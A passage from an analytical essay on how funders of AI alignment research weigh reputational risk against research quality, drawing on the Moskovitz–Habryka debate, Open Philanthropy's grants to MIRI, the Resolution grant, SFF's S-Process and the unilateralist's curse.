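These figures overstate the safe grant's value because they leave out its own chance of causing a scandal. If it has a 1.5% chance of causing the same 12-unit scandal, its value also falls to 1.02 and the two grants are equal again. The funder should compare the two grants' chances of scandal, and strangeness counts against the risky grant only to the extent that it makes a scandal more likely or more damaging.

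Spillovers can lead a funder to take too much risk. Suppose the funder bears only 2 of the 12 units of loss and others in the field bear the remaining 10. A funder that counts only its own losses will value the risky grant at 1.42 and make it, although the safe grant is better once everyone's losses are included.

Moskovitz's point about attention needs a separate term, because a grant takes up his attention whether or not there is a scandal. If understanding and defending the risky grant uses attention that would have produced 0.2 units elsewhere, the grant's advantage shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1. The break-even chance of a scandal then falls from 2.5% to about 0.8%.

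The numbers in this example are invented. They show that a fairly small chance of scandal can outweigh a real advantage in expected results if the scandal would be large compared with that advantage, but they aren't evidence that scandals are that large. A grant with an average yield of 5 units would still be worth 4.52 after the same 0.48-unit loss, so the argument for caution is strongest when two grants are close in expected results.

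### Does giving way invite more criticism?

Habryka also objected that giving in to pressure invites more of it, but he was less confident about this than about his other objections, writing that he had "less of a strong take here".

His argument is strongest when critics want a donor to stop funding something and can see that pressure worked. In the example, choosing the safe grant leaves the funder 0.18 units better off, but that gain disappears if the choice makes a later scandal of the same size 1.5 percentage points more likely.

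The argument is weaker against people who would attack anyway. A journalist looking for a story or a politician looking for an enemy has reason to attack whether or not the donor changes course. It is also weaker when a donor leaves an area before anyone has campaigned against it, since there is no campaign to reward. When a commenter pointed out that most of the recent bad press was about areas Good Ventures would keep funding, Moskovitz agreed that the attacks would continue but said he came from the "less is less" school of PR. Habryka replied that there would be less positive attention too.

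A donor could reduce the incentive by deciding which risks to accept before criticism arrives and keeping to that decision. But that requires a public standard, and Moskovitz wanted to say less about his decisions.

### Integrity as an asset

In *"PR" is corrosive; "reputation" is not*, Anna Salamon (2021) argued that people who try to manage "PR concerns" end up acting in harmful and confused ways. She thought they would generally do fine if they protected their reputation or honour instead. Someone who protects her honour wants to be known for keeping fixed standards. Managing PR means guessing what other people will object to, and their objections can change.

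Habryka put a similar argument to Moskovitz. He thought people value intellectual integrity and those who stand up for their values, so a funder that cut strange but important work would lose the respect of people whose help the field needs. A funder known for judging every proposal on its merits could answer complaints about a strange grant by pointing to that standard.

Successful strange grants could also improve a funder's reputation. If a success in the example also brought in 4 units of trust and new support, it would add 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 units to the risky grant's average. Even with the 4% chance of a scandal, the grant would then be worth 1.22 units, slightly more than the safe one. Wildeford's comparison with a limited currency can obscure this, because a funder may gain tolerance as well as use it up.

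But a donor who acts with integrity won't always fund strange work. His fixed standard may be to pay only for what he can defend, and Moskovitz told Habryka that he was trying to get "back into integrity" with his own values. Salamon's distinction gives both men a reason to dislike decisions based on guesses about headlines, but they can't use it to decide which grants to make.

A good reputation can also attract attacks. *Good Firms, Good Targets* (King and McDonnell, 2015) used data on corporate boycotts and found that activists were more likely to target companies that had tried to build a socially responsible image. The paper argued that such an image makes inconsistent behaviour more noticeable and more damaging, and that activists choose well-regarded companies to draw more attention to their causes.

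This could apply to a funder that claims to do the most good with its money. Critics will enjoy catching it doing something that looks wasteful, such as buying Wytham Abbey. But the comparison with companies is loose, because funders have no customers who can boycott them, and a company's efforts to look responsible are not the same as a long record of keeping to its principles.

### Guessing which grants will embarrass

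A funder can protect its reputation by turning down certain grants only if it can tell which ones would damage it. People close to the field disagreed even about digital minds research. Habryka said he would be very surprised if it damaged anyone's reputation much. Another commenter thought it an easy target, because his educated friends found it strange that anyone would spend money on the welfare of future machines. Both were relying on impressions. Good Ventures later became willing to fund such work again.

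Funders can't quickly settle such disagreements from experience. If each grant has an independent 4% chance of a scandal, a funder that makes 20 grants has a 44% chance of seeing none. If the risk is 1%, that chance is about 82%. So 20 grants without a scandal are only weak evidence that an area is safe, even though a 4% risk is well above the break-even point and a 1% risk is well below it.

Caution achieves less when a funder can't predict which grants will cause a scandal. Suppose an area contains 20 risky grants like the one in the example. Two of them each have a 25% chance of causing a 12-unit scandal, and the other 18 have no chance of causing one. Funding all 20 yields an average of 30 units but loses an average of 6 to scandals, leaving 24. Making 20 safe grants instead also yields 24. A funder who could identify the two dangerous grants and replace only those with safe ones would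 get 29.4 units. A funder who can't identify them gains nothing on average by leaving the area, and gives up the 18 harmless projects.

Leaving would still save attention, because nobody would have to examine or defend any of the 20 grants. It would also keep the donor from finding out afterwards that he had paid for something he disliked. Moskovitz cared about both of these benefits when he stopped trying to judge the grants one at a time.

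## The case that doubtful quality is the main obstacle

A funder that didn't worry about bad publicity might still reject most unusual alignment proposals, because many are weak and others are too hard to judge. If that is why these proposals are rejected, a funder more willing to risk its reputation would mostly pay for more bad research.

Dan Braun, who studies how AI models work internally, started an argument about this on LessWrong in May 2026. He thanked people whose ambitious safety research hadn't worked out, or hadn't yet. He wrote that job and funding incentives were "biased against research ambition", but he didn't mention embarrassment.

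Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agreed about jobs, because many are at AI companies that push staff towards the problems that matter to the company now. He didn't really agree about funding. He couldn't think of an ambitious direction he wanted the community to reward more, and he thought LessWrong's users were "too enthusiastic and credulous" about new ones. He was glad the Alignment Research Center had tried its theoretical work. But he thought mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, had probably been bad for the field because its researchers could have done something more useful.

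Shlegeris has a stake in this, since Redwood competes for the same money, and Coefficient Giving later recommended more than $70 million for it over two years. But Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has also criticized interpretability's popularity. He called the surge of interest "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. If he is right, funders have sometimes been too keen on ambitious research.

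Braun narrowed his claim as the discussion went on. Every research direction he had in mind was getting some money. His complaint was partly about pay, since he expected one of the researchers he admired could earn more than ten times as much at an AI company. He also thought ambitious grant proposals were very hard to evaluate because they seldom have good short-term milestones. He expected the same problem in probably any field and didn't know whether grantmakers could easily fix it.

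Max Nadeau, an associate program officer for technical AI safety at Coefficient Giving, replied that he could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the past year for researchers using mathematical methods to seek higher assurance that AI systems are safe. He counted only technical work by people who were trying to reduce the risk of misaligned AI and knew the LessWrong literature very well. The sum was more than Coefficient had spent on its two main calls for proposals in 2023 and 2024. Nadeau didn't think the figure settled the argument, and he wanted to spend more.

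His figure, about a ninth of what Coefficient committed to AI safety in 2025, shows that mathematical alignment research can get substantial funding. But he didn't say how many similar proposals Coefficient refused, or why, and his criteria left out anyone new to the field's literature.

### Too few people who can judge

Another commenter guessed that only a few dozen people could seriously evaluate a typical ambitious proposal, even with a lot of effort. Those people often have strong opinions that count against the proposal, and projects of their own that they find more exciting. The commenter was about 80% confident, but had never been present when a funder decided on a project far from mainstream machine learning.

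Funders may be underusing the people who can already judge proposals. Braun wrote that leading interpretability researchers get far fewer requests to assess proposals than they could handle, and he expected the same in other areas. Training more judges would be slower. Commenters disagreed about how well MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, had taught "research taste", the ability to tell which problems are worth pursuing. They agreed that taste is hard to teach partly because people rarely find out whether theirs has improved.

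Evaluators may also favour people they know. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to deal with someone he already knew than with a stranger from the internet. An unknown applicant with an unconventional idea therefore needs the most attention, which evaluators have little time to give.

A sensible funder that doesn't care about publicity can still refuse good work if its reviewers judge quality poorly. Suppose 10 of 100 unusual proposals are worth funding. Expert reviewers approve 8 of those 10 and 9 of the other 90, so 8 of their 17 approvals (47%) are worth funding. Reviewers who can barely follow the work approve 6 of the good proposals and 36 of the others, so 6 of their 42 approvals (14%) are worth funding.

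If a grant needs at least a 20% chance of being good to beat the alternatives, the funder with expert reviewers should make all 17 grants they approve. The funder with poor reviewers should make none, so it will miss all 10 good proposals. It will look timid to outsiders, but a promise of friendly press coverage wouldn't change its decision, while better reviewers would. A funder that expects very large successes might accept a 14% chance, so how much damage poor reviewers do also depends on how much a success is worth.

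### Open Philanthropy tries to judge MIRI

In 2016, Open Philanthropy tried to evaluate Agent Foundations, MIRI's main programme, in which researchers looked for mathematical principles that a highly reliable reasoning system should follow. Open Philanthropy found the work especially difficult to evaluate and published a long account of its attempt.

MIRI submitted five recent results. Four were about how to assign reasonable probabilities to logical statements that would take too much computation to check, and the fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself. Open Philanthropy sent the work to four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. It struggled to find an outside reviewer with the right background for one of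 the papers. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

The advisers and the outside reviewers generally thought the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". One paper did impress its outside reviewer, and another got very mixed reviews. After talking to its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years.

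Most of the advisers also didn't think that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks of AI. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, most alignment researchers are preparing for roughly that situation.

MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed by its work, whether or not it had made real progress, unless they had much more time to discuss it. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence about the work's quality, though people with weak research might make the same prediction. Christiano had thought about the subject longest and tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. Open Philanthropy had also asked for a selection of papers that favoured newer staff, so the papers may not have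 been MIRI's strongest.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the $1.5 million a year for two years it had considered, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It made the grant because it thought it could be wrong about the research, and because it valued MIRI's early work explaining the alignment problem and the researchers MIRI had inspired.

Reputation also played a part. Open Philanthropy chose the sum it thought would most accurately "signal our attitude toward MIRI". It believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers dismiss the alignment problem, or avoid it for fear of association with MIRI. But Open Philanthropy gave its doubts about the research as the main reason for refusing the larger grant.

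### One enthusiastic reviewer

A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, 2.5 times as much per year as before. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) attributes the increase largely to two changes, one of which was a very positive review of MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The reviewer was a machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so excited about MIRI's work.

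Logical induction, one of the five results from 2016, did more than any other result to change the funder's mind, but the outside academics had not reviewed it. MIRI hadn't written it up yet and wanted it kept confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano assessed it.

One enthusiast after a dozen mostly unimpressed reviewers could be luck, and Open Philanthropy was still sceptical after weighing all its advisers' opinions. But it wanted to know whether there was a "nontrivial chance" that the research would turn out to be extremely valuable, and one highly qualified enthusiast is better evidence of that than of the work's average quality. Some funders use similar reasoning when they adopt a golden ticket, a rule that lets one reviewer secure funding for a proposal the rest of the panel would reject.

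Open Philanthropy had also made several more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach. This worry eased in the same year that the evidence of quality improved, so we can't tell how much the grant would have grown if only one of them had changed. The write-up does, however, discuss the review at much greater length.

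### What became of the research

MIRI received two more large grants for general support, which brought the total to about $14.6 million.

| Year | Grant | Period | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | First large review of MIRI's research |
| 2017 | $3.75M | Three years | A very positive review, and less worry about signalling |
| 2019 | $2.65M | Two years | A committee's combined judgements set the sum |
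| 2020 | $7.70M | Two years | A new donor partnership supplied $1.46M |

Outsiders had less and less research to judge during these years. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) announced that its research would now be "nondisclosed-by-default", so donors would have to trust the organisation without reading most of its work. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) reported that staff saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

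The 2020 grant and the money still to come from 2019 together covered roughly 60% of the budget that MIRI (2020) predicted for the next two years. In 2017, Open Philanthropy had aimed for about half. Part of the 2020 grant came through a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, but MIRI later added that Open Philanthropy had decided not to go ahead with the partnership.

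MIRI's director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that the unpublished research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". MIRI had started it in 2017 to look for new foundations for alignable AI that didn't rely on the usual machine learning methods. Soares didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. He also thought the work was going too slowly, given how soon very capable AI might arrive.

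The project's failure doesn't show that the 2016 reviewers were right, because the project began after their review. Work on agent foundations continued alongside it, and in 2020 MIRI's researchers were still publishing new mathematical frameworks for describing agents. The failure also doesn't show that the grants were a mistake, since a funder that practises hits-based giving expects most of its risky grants to fail. Open Philanthropy had claimed only a "nontrivial chance" of great value, which is too vague to check against a single result.

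MIRI itself later lost much of its hope for technical solutions. MIRI (2024) announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research, because it thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress fast enough.

### Does theory by established researchers count as unconventional?

Coefficient's $160 million grant to Resolution suggests that big funders will back risky theory, though it may not settle the question. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) reported the grant in July, a month after the organisation's launch. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base and $52 million depends on both hiring success and computing needs. These conditions concern whether Resolution can grow, and the announcement mentions none about research results. The base includes a small budget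 for grants to outside researchers, which will let people who understand the mathematics make some funding decisions.

Resolution's founders want principled reasons to believe that an AI system that behaves well in tests will also behave well in situations nobody can test. These reasons could come from a better scientific understanding of deep learning, or from an asymptotic guarantee, which is a proof that a training method brings the chance of unsafe behaviour down to a tolerable level given enough time and data. The founders hope to prove this under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. They don't expect to prove it for real neural networks. They also plan to use AI heavily in the research, though they aren't confident this will work in time.

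Debate, a method in which AI systems argue and a judge decides who is right, shows how theory of this kind can be easier to evaluate. Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, told 80,000 Hours about experiments at OpenAI with human debaters. A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw. Irving said that researchers can easily model this problem mathematically but have no good solution. He hopes to prove, in simplified cases, which training methods overcome such obstacles and which don't. Reviewers can tell what would count as success, even if they can't predict whether he will achieve it.

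Resolution's founders write that every one of their bets could fail, so its research is high-variance. It is also fairly novel, judging by their account of the field. They say that no large alignment organisation focuses on theory, and that safety research at AI companies has collapsed into too few bets, most of them purely empirical.

But the grant seems unlikely to embarrass anyone. Irving was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute and helped develop the standard method of training AI models on human feedback. His co-founder Daniel Murfet left a tenured post in pure mathematics. Several of the founders come from the team that ran the British government's Alignment Project. The grant shows that Coefficient will risk a huge sum on work that may fail, but it is weak evidence of whether Coefficient would fund ridiculous-sounding ideas or unknown researchers.

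The founders' records may also have made the decision easier. The decision took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, and the sum was 320 times MIRI's first grant. The comparison is rough, because Coefficient is in more of a hurry than it was in 2016 and has far more money to spend. Even so, Resolution lists agent foundations, which left Open Philanthropy's advisers unconvinced, among the areas it is excited about. Agent foundations would be only a small part of Resolution's work, but its inclusion suggests that a funder may accept a subject more readily from people it already trusts.

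Unknown researchers could even end up worse off. Resolution's founders admit they may worsen the shortage of experienced people who can start new organisations, and they don't plan to hire researchers who still need substantial mentorship.

### What each explanation predicts

If quality explains refusals, different proposals should fail than if embarrassment does.

| Situation | If quality decides | If embarrassment decides |
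|---|---|---|
| A weak proposal on a respectable subject | It fails | It has a better chance than it deserves |
| A strong proposal on a subject that invites ridicule | It succeeds | It fails |
| The applicant gives the same work a duller title | No change | Its chances improve |
| A respected expert praises the work | Its chances improve | Little change |
| The funder can keep the grant private | No change | Its chances improve |
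| Another funder with equal expertise faces less criticism | It decides the same way | It accepts what the exposed funder refused |

Some of these predictions could hold for other reasons. Praise from a respected expert could also help an embarrassing project, because it gives the funder something to show critics. A duller title may help for a reason unrelated to reputation if it tells reviewers more clearly what the applicant plans to do.

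MIRI's history mostly fits the quality explanation. It was an odd organisation that some mainstream researchers didn't want to be associated with, and its funding rose after an outstanding researcher praised its work. Nadeau's $40 million and the Resolution grant don't help us choose between the two explanations. Mathematics seldom attracts ridicule, so both predict that good mathematical proposals will get money.

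Good Ventures' withdrawals in 2024 are much harder to attribute to doubts about quality, because it stopped funding both strong and weak projects in areas that Moskovitz generally thought were valuable. His low conviction about some of these areas only partly reflected how valuable he thought they were. Doubts about quality may therefore explain most refusals of mathematical alignment research but few refusals in areas like digital minds.

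The two explanations can also overlap in a reviewer's judgment. David Krueger, an AI professor, told Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". A reviewer who finds a subject ridiculous may sincerely give a low score to a proposal on it, and the funder will then record that it rejected the proposal on quality. Reviewers may also mark down research simply because it is new, a separate bias that experimenters have looked for in other sciences.

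A funder could use its own records to test whether doubtful quality is the main obstacle. Before each decision, reviewers would score the quality of the research, and different staff would estimate how much public criticism the grant might attract. The funder could then compare proposals with equal quality scores. If it had funded 30% of those expected to attract little criticism but only 10% of those expected to attract a lot, the reviewers' judgments of quality could not explain the gap. The records would still leave out researchers who never applied because they expected a refusal.

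## The case for spreading awkward work across several funders

Moskovitz and Habryka disagreed about how much strange research helps, but neither wanted one couple to pay for most of it. Moskovitz hoped a more varied group of donors would take on the areas he had left and share the work of making and defending decisions as well as the bills. Habryka wanted more funders so that one donor's worries about reputation wouldn't determine which conclusions researchers could reach.

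Agreeing in principle had achieved little. Habryka had worked for years on projects to bring in other donors, and he said Open Philanthropy had declined to fund them and discouraged him from continuing. Moskovitz was sorry to hear it. He had thought the field was gaining a real variety of funders when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX set up its foundation, and he became fixated on the lack of variety after FTX collapsed.

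### Ways to share the choosing and the blame

The simplest arrangement is for independent donors to fund different projects. Each donor is responsible for its own choices and doesn't have to persuade the others.

In regranting, a donor gives somebody else a budget to award. Manifund, an online platform, publishes everything and lets its regrantors decide independently, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. FAR.AI, a research organisation, uses a $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy to support researchers nominated by experts. FAR.AI names the source of the money on its website, so a journalist could easily trace an awkward grant back to Open Philanthropy.

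A donor who pays for regranting can refuse to renew the budget, so regrantors have a reason not to displease the donor. An endowed fund removes that reason because the donor gives a legally independent organisation a large sum once. The organisation then decides what to fund and whether to spend the money quickly or over decades.

Anonymous donors keep their names from the public and sometimes from the recipient. The people who move the money usually know the donor's name, and any of them could reveal it. Anonymity can also hide a conflict of interest. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies and their executives, but it couldn't apply that rule to a donor whose name it didn't know. A funder can instead leave a grant off its public list. The bulletin gives no total for Coefficient Giving's unlisted AI safety grants because its author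 didn't know the figure.

A pooled fund links every contributor to every grant. The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for the British Alignment Project and chose 60. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the money, so critics could associate the company with any of the 60.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the grants | What it hides, and from whom |
|---|---|---|
| Independent donors | Each donor | Nothing |
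| Regranting | Whoever receives the budget | Usually nothing, though the donor may learn of a grant only afterwards |
| Endowed fund | The fund itself | Little at first, but the public may forget where the money came from |
| Anonymous grant | The donor | The donor's name, from the public and sometimes the recipient |
| Unlisted grant | The funder | The whole grant, from the public |
| Pooled fund | Whoever runs the pool | Often, which contributor's money went to which project |
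| SFF's procedure | Evaluators, then Tallinn | Some evaluators' names, from the public |

### How the Survival and Flourishing Fund combines judgements

SFF's procedure lets one enthusiastic evaluator fund a project that the others dislike. Before it is evaluated, an application normally needs a "speculation grant", an early award from someone the fund has given a budget. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one, according to the *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*.

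The software then takes the evaluators in turn, repeatedly, and each time allocates some money according to the curves that evaluator has entered (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). A project's next dollar is usually worth less once it has some funding, so the money from an evaluator's later turns tends to go to other projects.

Suppose Tallinn entrusts $100,000 to each of three evaluators. One thinks the first $60,000 for a strange project would do more good than anything else on the list, and the other two think the project is worthless. The project would get nothing in a majority vote, but under SFF's procedure it gets $60,000, and its supporter has $40,000 left for other projects.

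The two objectors can't block the grant, but they can publicly disown it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund puts one asterisk beside a recommendation if one evaluator disowns it, and two if more than one does. Only two of the roughly 90 recommendations listed for 2025 have asterisks. At least two evaluators disowned the larger one, which was $667,000 for a company called Ovelle Bio.

That year SFF also created a simulated evaluator whose curves were the average of everyone's, and it accounted for about a tenth of the money. It recommended $676,000 of the $919,000 that went to FAR.AI, but nothing for MIRI or for the group that applies ideas from biology and social science to AI. Averaging alone might still have given them money, because other evaluators had already recommended at least $1 million for each, which may have made further money seem less useful.

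Almost $10 million of SFF's 2025 total was in matching pledges, which a recipient can collect only by raising money elsewhere. MIRI's share included a $1.39 million pledge that required it to raise the same amount from other donors. One of SFF's aims was to diversify the field's funding, but a pledge does little for that if the other donors would have given anyway.

Under this procedure, Tallinn's name still appears beside every grant, and he can change the final amounts or fund projects that no evaluator recommended. He therefore can't tell critics that somebody else made the decision.

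In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) announced a platform that opens a similar procedure to many funders at once. Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round on condition that others matched it, and Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million. Two donors were anonymous. Funders who want the same project split its cost in proportion to their budgets. If Tallinn and Moskovitz both wanted a project to have $30,000, Tallinn would pay $20,000 and Moskovitz $10,000. If only Tallinn wanted it, he would pay the full $30,000.

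No funder can veto another's grant. Moskovitz can therefore take part without paying for people he dislikes, but he can't stop them from receiving money through a platform that lists him as a funder. Participants can read almost all the evaluations before they commit money. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the evaluators, wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the only restriction on joining is that participants must be trusted to respect confidentiality.

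Funders on the platform can also give chosen people budgets to spend immediately. If a project that one of these people has already funded receives money in the next round, that money first refills the person's budget. This rewards people who back a strange project before others see its value. Someone whose choices never win later support will run out of money unless a funder gives them more.

### Does an endowment free the donor from blame?

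During the 2024 argument, a commenter suggested that Good Ventures could endow a fund for strange work and tell critics that it didn't control the fund's choices. Moskovitz's team had already talked him out of this idea, and he cited the 2019 grant linked to the district attorney Chesa Boudin as evidence that critics wouldn't accept the excuse.

That grant isn't a close match for an endowment, because Good Ventures chose the grantee itself instead of leaving the choice to an independent board. But the people who blamed Moskovitz overlooked that the grant had an unrelated purpose and that the group supported Boudin only in later years, so they would probably have overlooked an independent board too.

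Habryka agreed that Good Ventures would still get the blame. He also thought it was wrong to put layers between a donor and a project just to avoid being associated with it, and warned that this causes "large negative externalities and loss of trust". People who discover a link that a donor tried to obscure may start to suspect the donor's other grants, and other funders who use similar arrangements.

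He still favoured endowments because they would diversify the field's funding. He had advocated them many times, though by 2024 he thought it was too late. Moskovitz was sympathetic and said he might return to the idea in some years if it became impossible to attract enough other funders.

The two men were judging endowments by different standards. An endowment may be a good way to create a funder that can disagree with the original donor, even if it is a poor way to avoid blame. A donor who wants only to create an independent funder can announce the gift without losing that benefit.

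An endowment wouldn't satisfy Moskovitz's wish to pay only for what he endorsed, though. He had written that he wanted "agency over our grants", but after endowing a fund he would have even less control, and he couldn't respond to a bad grant by withholding the next one.

### When splitting reduces the damage

In the earlier example, a 4% chance of a scandal that destroys 12 units of value reduced the risky grant's expected value from 1.5 units to 1.02, below the safe grant's 1.2. Suppose instead that five separate donors support equal parts of the field, and that a scandal damages only the donor who made the grant and the work that depends on that donor. The scandal would then destroy a fifth as much value, 2.4 units. The expected loss would be 0.04 × 2.4 = 0.096 units, so the risky grant would be worth about 1.40 units, more than the safe one.

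If critics blame the whole field regardless of who funded the work, a scandal still destroys 12 units and the grant is still worth 1.02. Splitting the grant would only make it more tempting to the donor, who would bear less of the harm.

Most scandals probably fall between these extremes. The table shows the result when part of the loss affects the whole field and only the rest shrinks to a fifth.

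| Part of the loss that hits the whole field | Units a scandal destroys | Expected value of the risky grant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 1.40 |
| A quarter | 4.8 | 1.31 |
| Half | 7.2 | 1.21 |
| Three quarters | 9.6 | 1.12 |
| All | 12 | 1.02 |

The risky grant is better than the safe one if less than about 53% of the loss falls on the whole field. These figures apply when five donors each make a different grant. If all five contribute to the same grant, critics can blame all five, so sharing the funding may not reduce the damage at all.

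Moskovitz's experience suggests that much of the damage from a very big scandal falls on everyone in the field. He wrote that having another foundation in the field hadn't protected him, because outsiders saw him as just another "adherent of SBF's worldview" (SBF is Sam Bankman-Fried). Another commenter pointed out that journalists described Lighthaven, the conference venue run by Habryka's organisation, as an effective altruist venue whether or not Open Philanthropy paid for it.

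But FTX was an enormous fraud, and a mocking article about one research grant may hurt only the donor it names. Moskovitz claimed only that spreading work across funders reduces some risks "some of the time".

A clearer benefit of splitting awkward work among several funders is that it saves attention. Moskovitz found it draining to defend work he wasn't convinced by, but a donor who believes in the same work may not mind defending it. The defense could therefore take less effort in total, even if the number of critics stayed the same.

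### When any one of five funders can say yes

The commenter who mentioned Lighthaven also worried that new funders might care less than Good Ventures about the reputation of the whole movement. But a field with many funders would have a problem even if they all cared equally. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several people who all want what is best for everyone, any of whom can start a project alone. Each estimates the project's value with some error. If the project is harmful, it goes ahead as soon as one person overestimates its value enough to start it, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group.

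If each of *N* funders has a probability *p* of wrongly backing a harmful project, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For five funders with a 10% chance each, this is about 41%. In the paper's model, the chance of a mistake also depends on how harmful the project is. If a project's true value is one standard deviation of error below zero, one person would wrongly back it about 16% of the time, but at least one of four people would do so about half the time.

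Having several funders also gives good projects more chances to be funded. Suppose each of five funders has a 30% chance of backing a strange but valuable project and a 10% chance of backing a harmful one. Each project's overall chance of being funded depends heavily on how many of the five must agree.

| Rule | Harmful project gets money | Good but strange project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| One funder decides alone | 10% | 30% |
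| Any one of five can fund it | 41% | 83% |
| At least two of five must agree | 8% | 47% |
| A majority of five must agree | 1% | 16% |

A majority vote almost eliminates the chance that the harmful project is funded, but it also makes the good one less likely to be funded than it would be with a single funder. Requiring two supporters is better than a single funder on both counts. The percentages are invented, but they give a funder worried about the curse some reason to ask for a second supporter before backing a project that might harm others. The curse matters much less for research that would merely be useless, because a failed theory mostly wastes its funder's money.

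Bostrom and colleagues proposed several remedies. Funders can share their information and reasoning before they decide. They can also demand stronger evidence before acting alone. A funder's decision matters only if everyone else has refused, so the funder should consider what those refusals imply. In one version of the model, a lone decision-maker should act whenever the evidence looks favourable at all, but each of four decision-makers should wait until it is one standard deviation above that threshold. Finally, funders can keep their own opinions but act on a majority vote, or on a guess about how the others would vote.

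Sharing reasons looks like the easiest remedy, but it conflicts with Moskovitz's wish to say less. One commenter wished Good Ventures had explained the hazards it saw in the areas it was leaving, so that other donors could consider them. Lightcone Commons encourages evaluators to share their reasoning and leaves each funder free to ignore it.

The same arithmetic works against a project when any one person can block it. If each of five co-funders has a veto and a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good project, at least one will block it 41% of the time. A host charity that can refuse to handle a grant has a similar power.

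One objection is that much progress came from people who ignored their peers. The paper discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most people with access to them presumably thought it was a bad idea. It says that people may remember the successes of such people better than their failures, but that acting alone may still have done good overall where other pressures made people too timid. If fear of embarrassment already makes each alignment funder reject too much, adding funders could bring the field closer to the right amount of risk.

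### Will donors from AI companies judge for themselves?

Adding funders makes both good and harmful projects more likely to get money, but only if the funders' errors are independent. If ten new donors all follow the same adviser, a good project with a 30% chance of convincing the adviser still has only a 30% chance of being funded. If each donor judged it separately, with the same 30% chance of approving it, its chance would be 97%. A harmful project's chance would also rise, from 10% to 65%. Donors who follow one adviser can share the costs and perhaps the criticism, but they don't add any judgement.

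Anthropic's staff are the most obvious source of new donors. The company had more than 2,500 employees when Fore (2026) described the wealth its stock market listing would create, in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*. Many AI researchers have ties to effective altruism, and Woo expected that some of their money could go to causes that mainstream philanthropy overlooks, such as the welfare of wild animals, in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare*. These researchers may therefore be willing to support subjects that embarrass other donors.

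It is less clear whether they will reach their own conclusions about alignment research. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reported in March 2026 that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. Karnofsky, whose essay is still the basis for Coefficient's policy on risky grants, now works at Anthropic.

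Coefficient has asked for more funders to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". Transformer pointed out that this would work only if Anthropic's employees didn't leave their decisions to Coefficient. But Coefficient's staff wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that they already advise dozens of other AI safety funders, some of which have billions to give. Habryka foresaw a version of this problem in 2024. He thought that if a new donor brought more than about $200 million, some staff should leave Open Philanthropy and set up a separate organisation, because those who stayed would keep Moskovitz's reputation in mind when they advised the new donor. Moskovitz replied that other large donors would make Open Philanthropy more independent of him, since his power came from the lack of alternatives.

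Going elsewhere for advice may not help much if there are as few AI safety grantmakers as Hazell estimated. Of the seven evaluators Habryka had confirmed for his platform's first round, two had also served in SFF's 2025 round and a third ran the Long-Term Future Fund. They disagree with Coefficient on many things, so a donor who follows them adds a different view, but several such donors would again be relying on the same few people.

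Anthropic's employees could add technical judgement, because many of them work on the systems that alignment researchers study. But they also have a financial interest in the company, which Coefficient's critics would notice. According to Transformer, groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt AI development, and MIRI were unlikely to receive much of this money. An employee might fund research on shrimp or conscious software but hesitate to fund work that could lower the value of Anthropic's shares. Researchers who want to show that Anthropic's methods are unsafe may therefore need donors with no stake in the company.

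## Do reviewers mark down novel research, and are they wrong to?

An unusual proposal gets money only if someone judges it favourably, however many funders there are. Economists and other researchers who study science funding have tested whether reviewers mark proposals down for being new. Most of their evidence comes from medicine, where public agencies make thousands of grants a year and librarians index most of the resulting papers.

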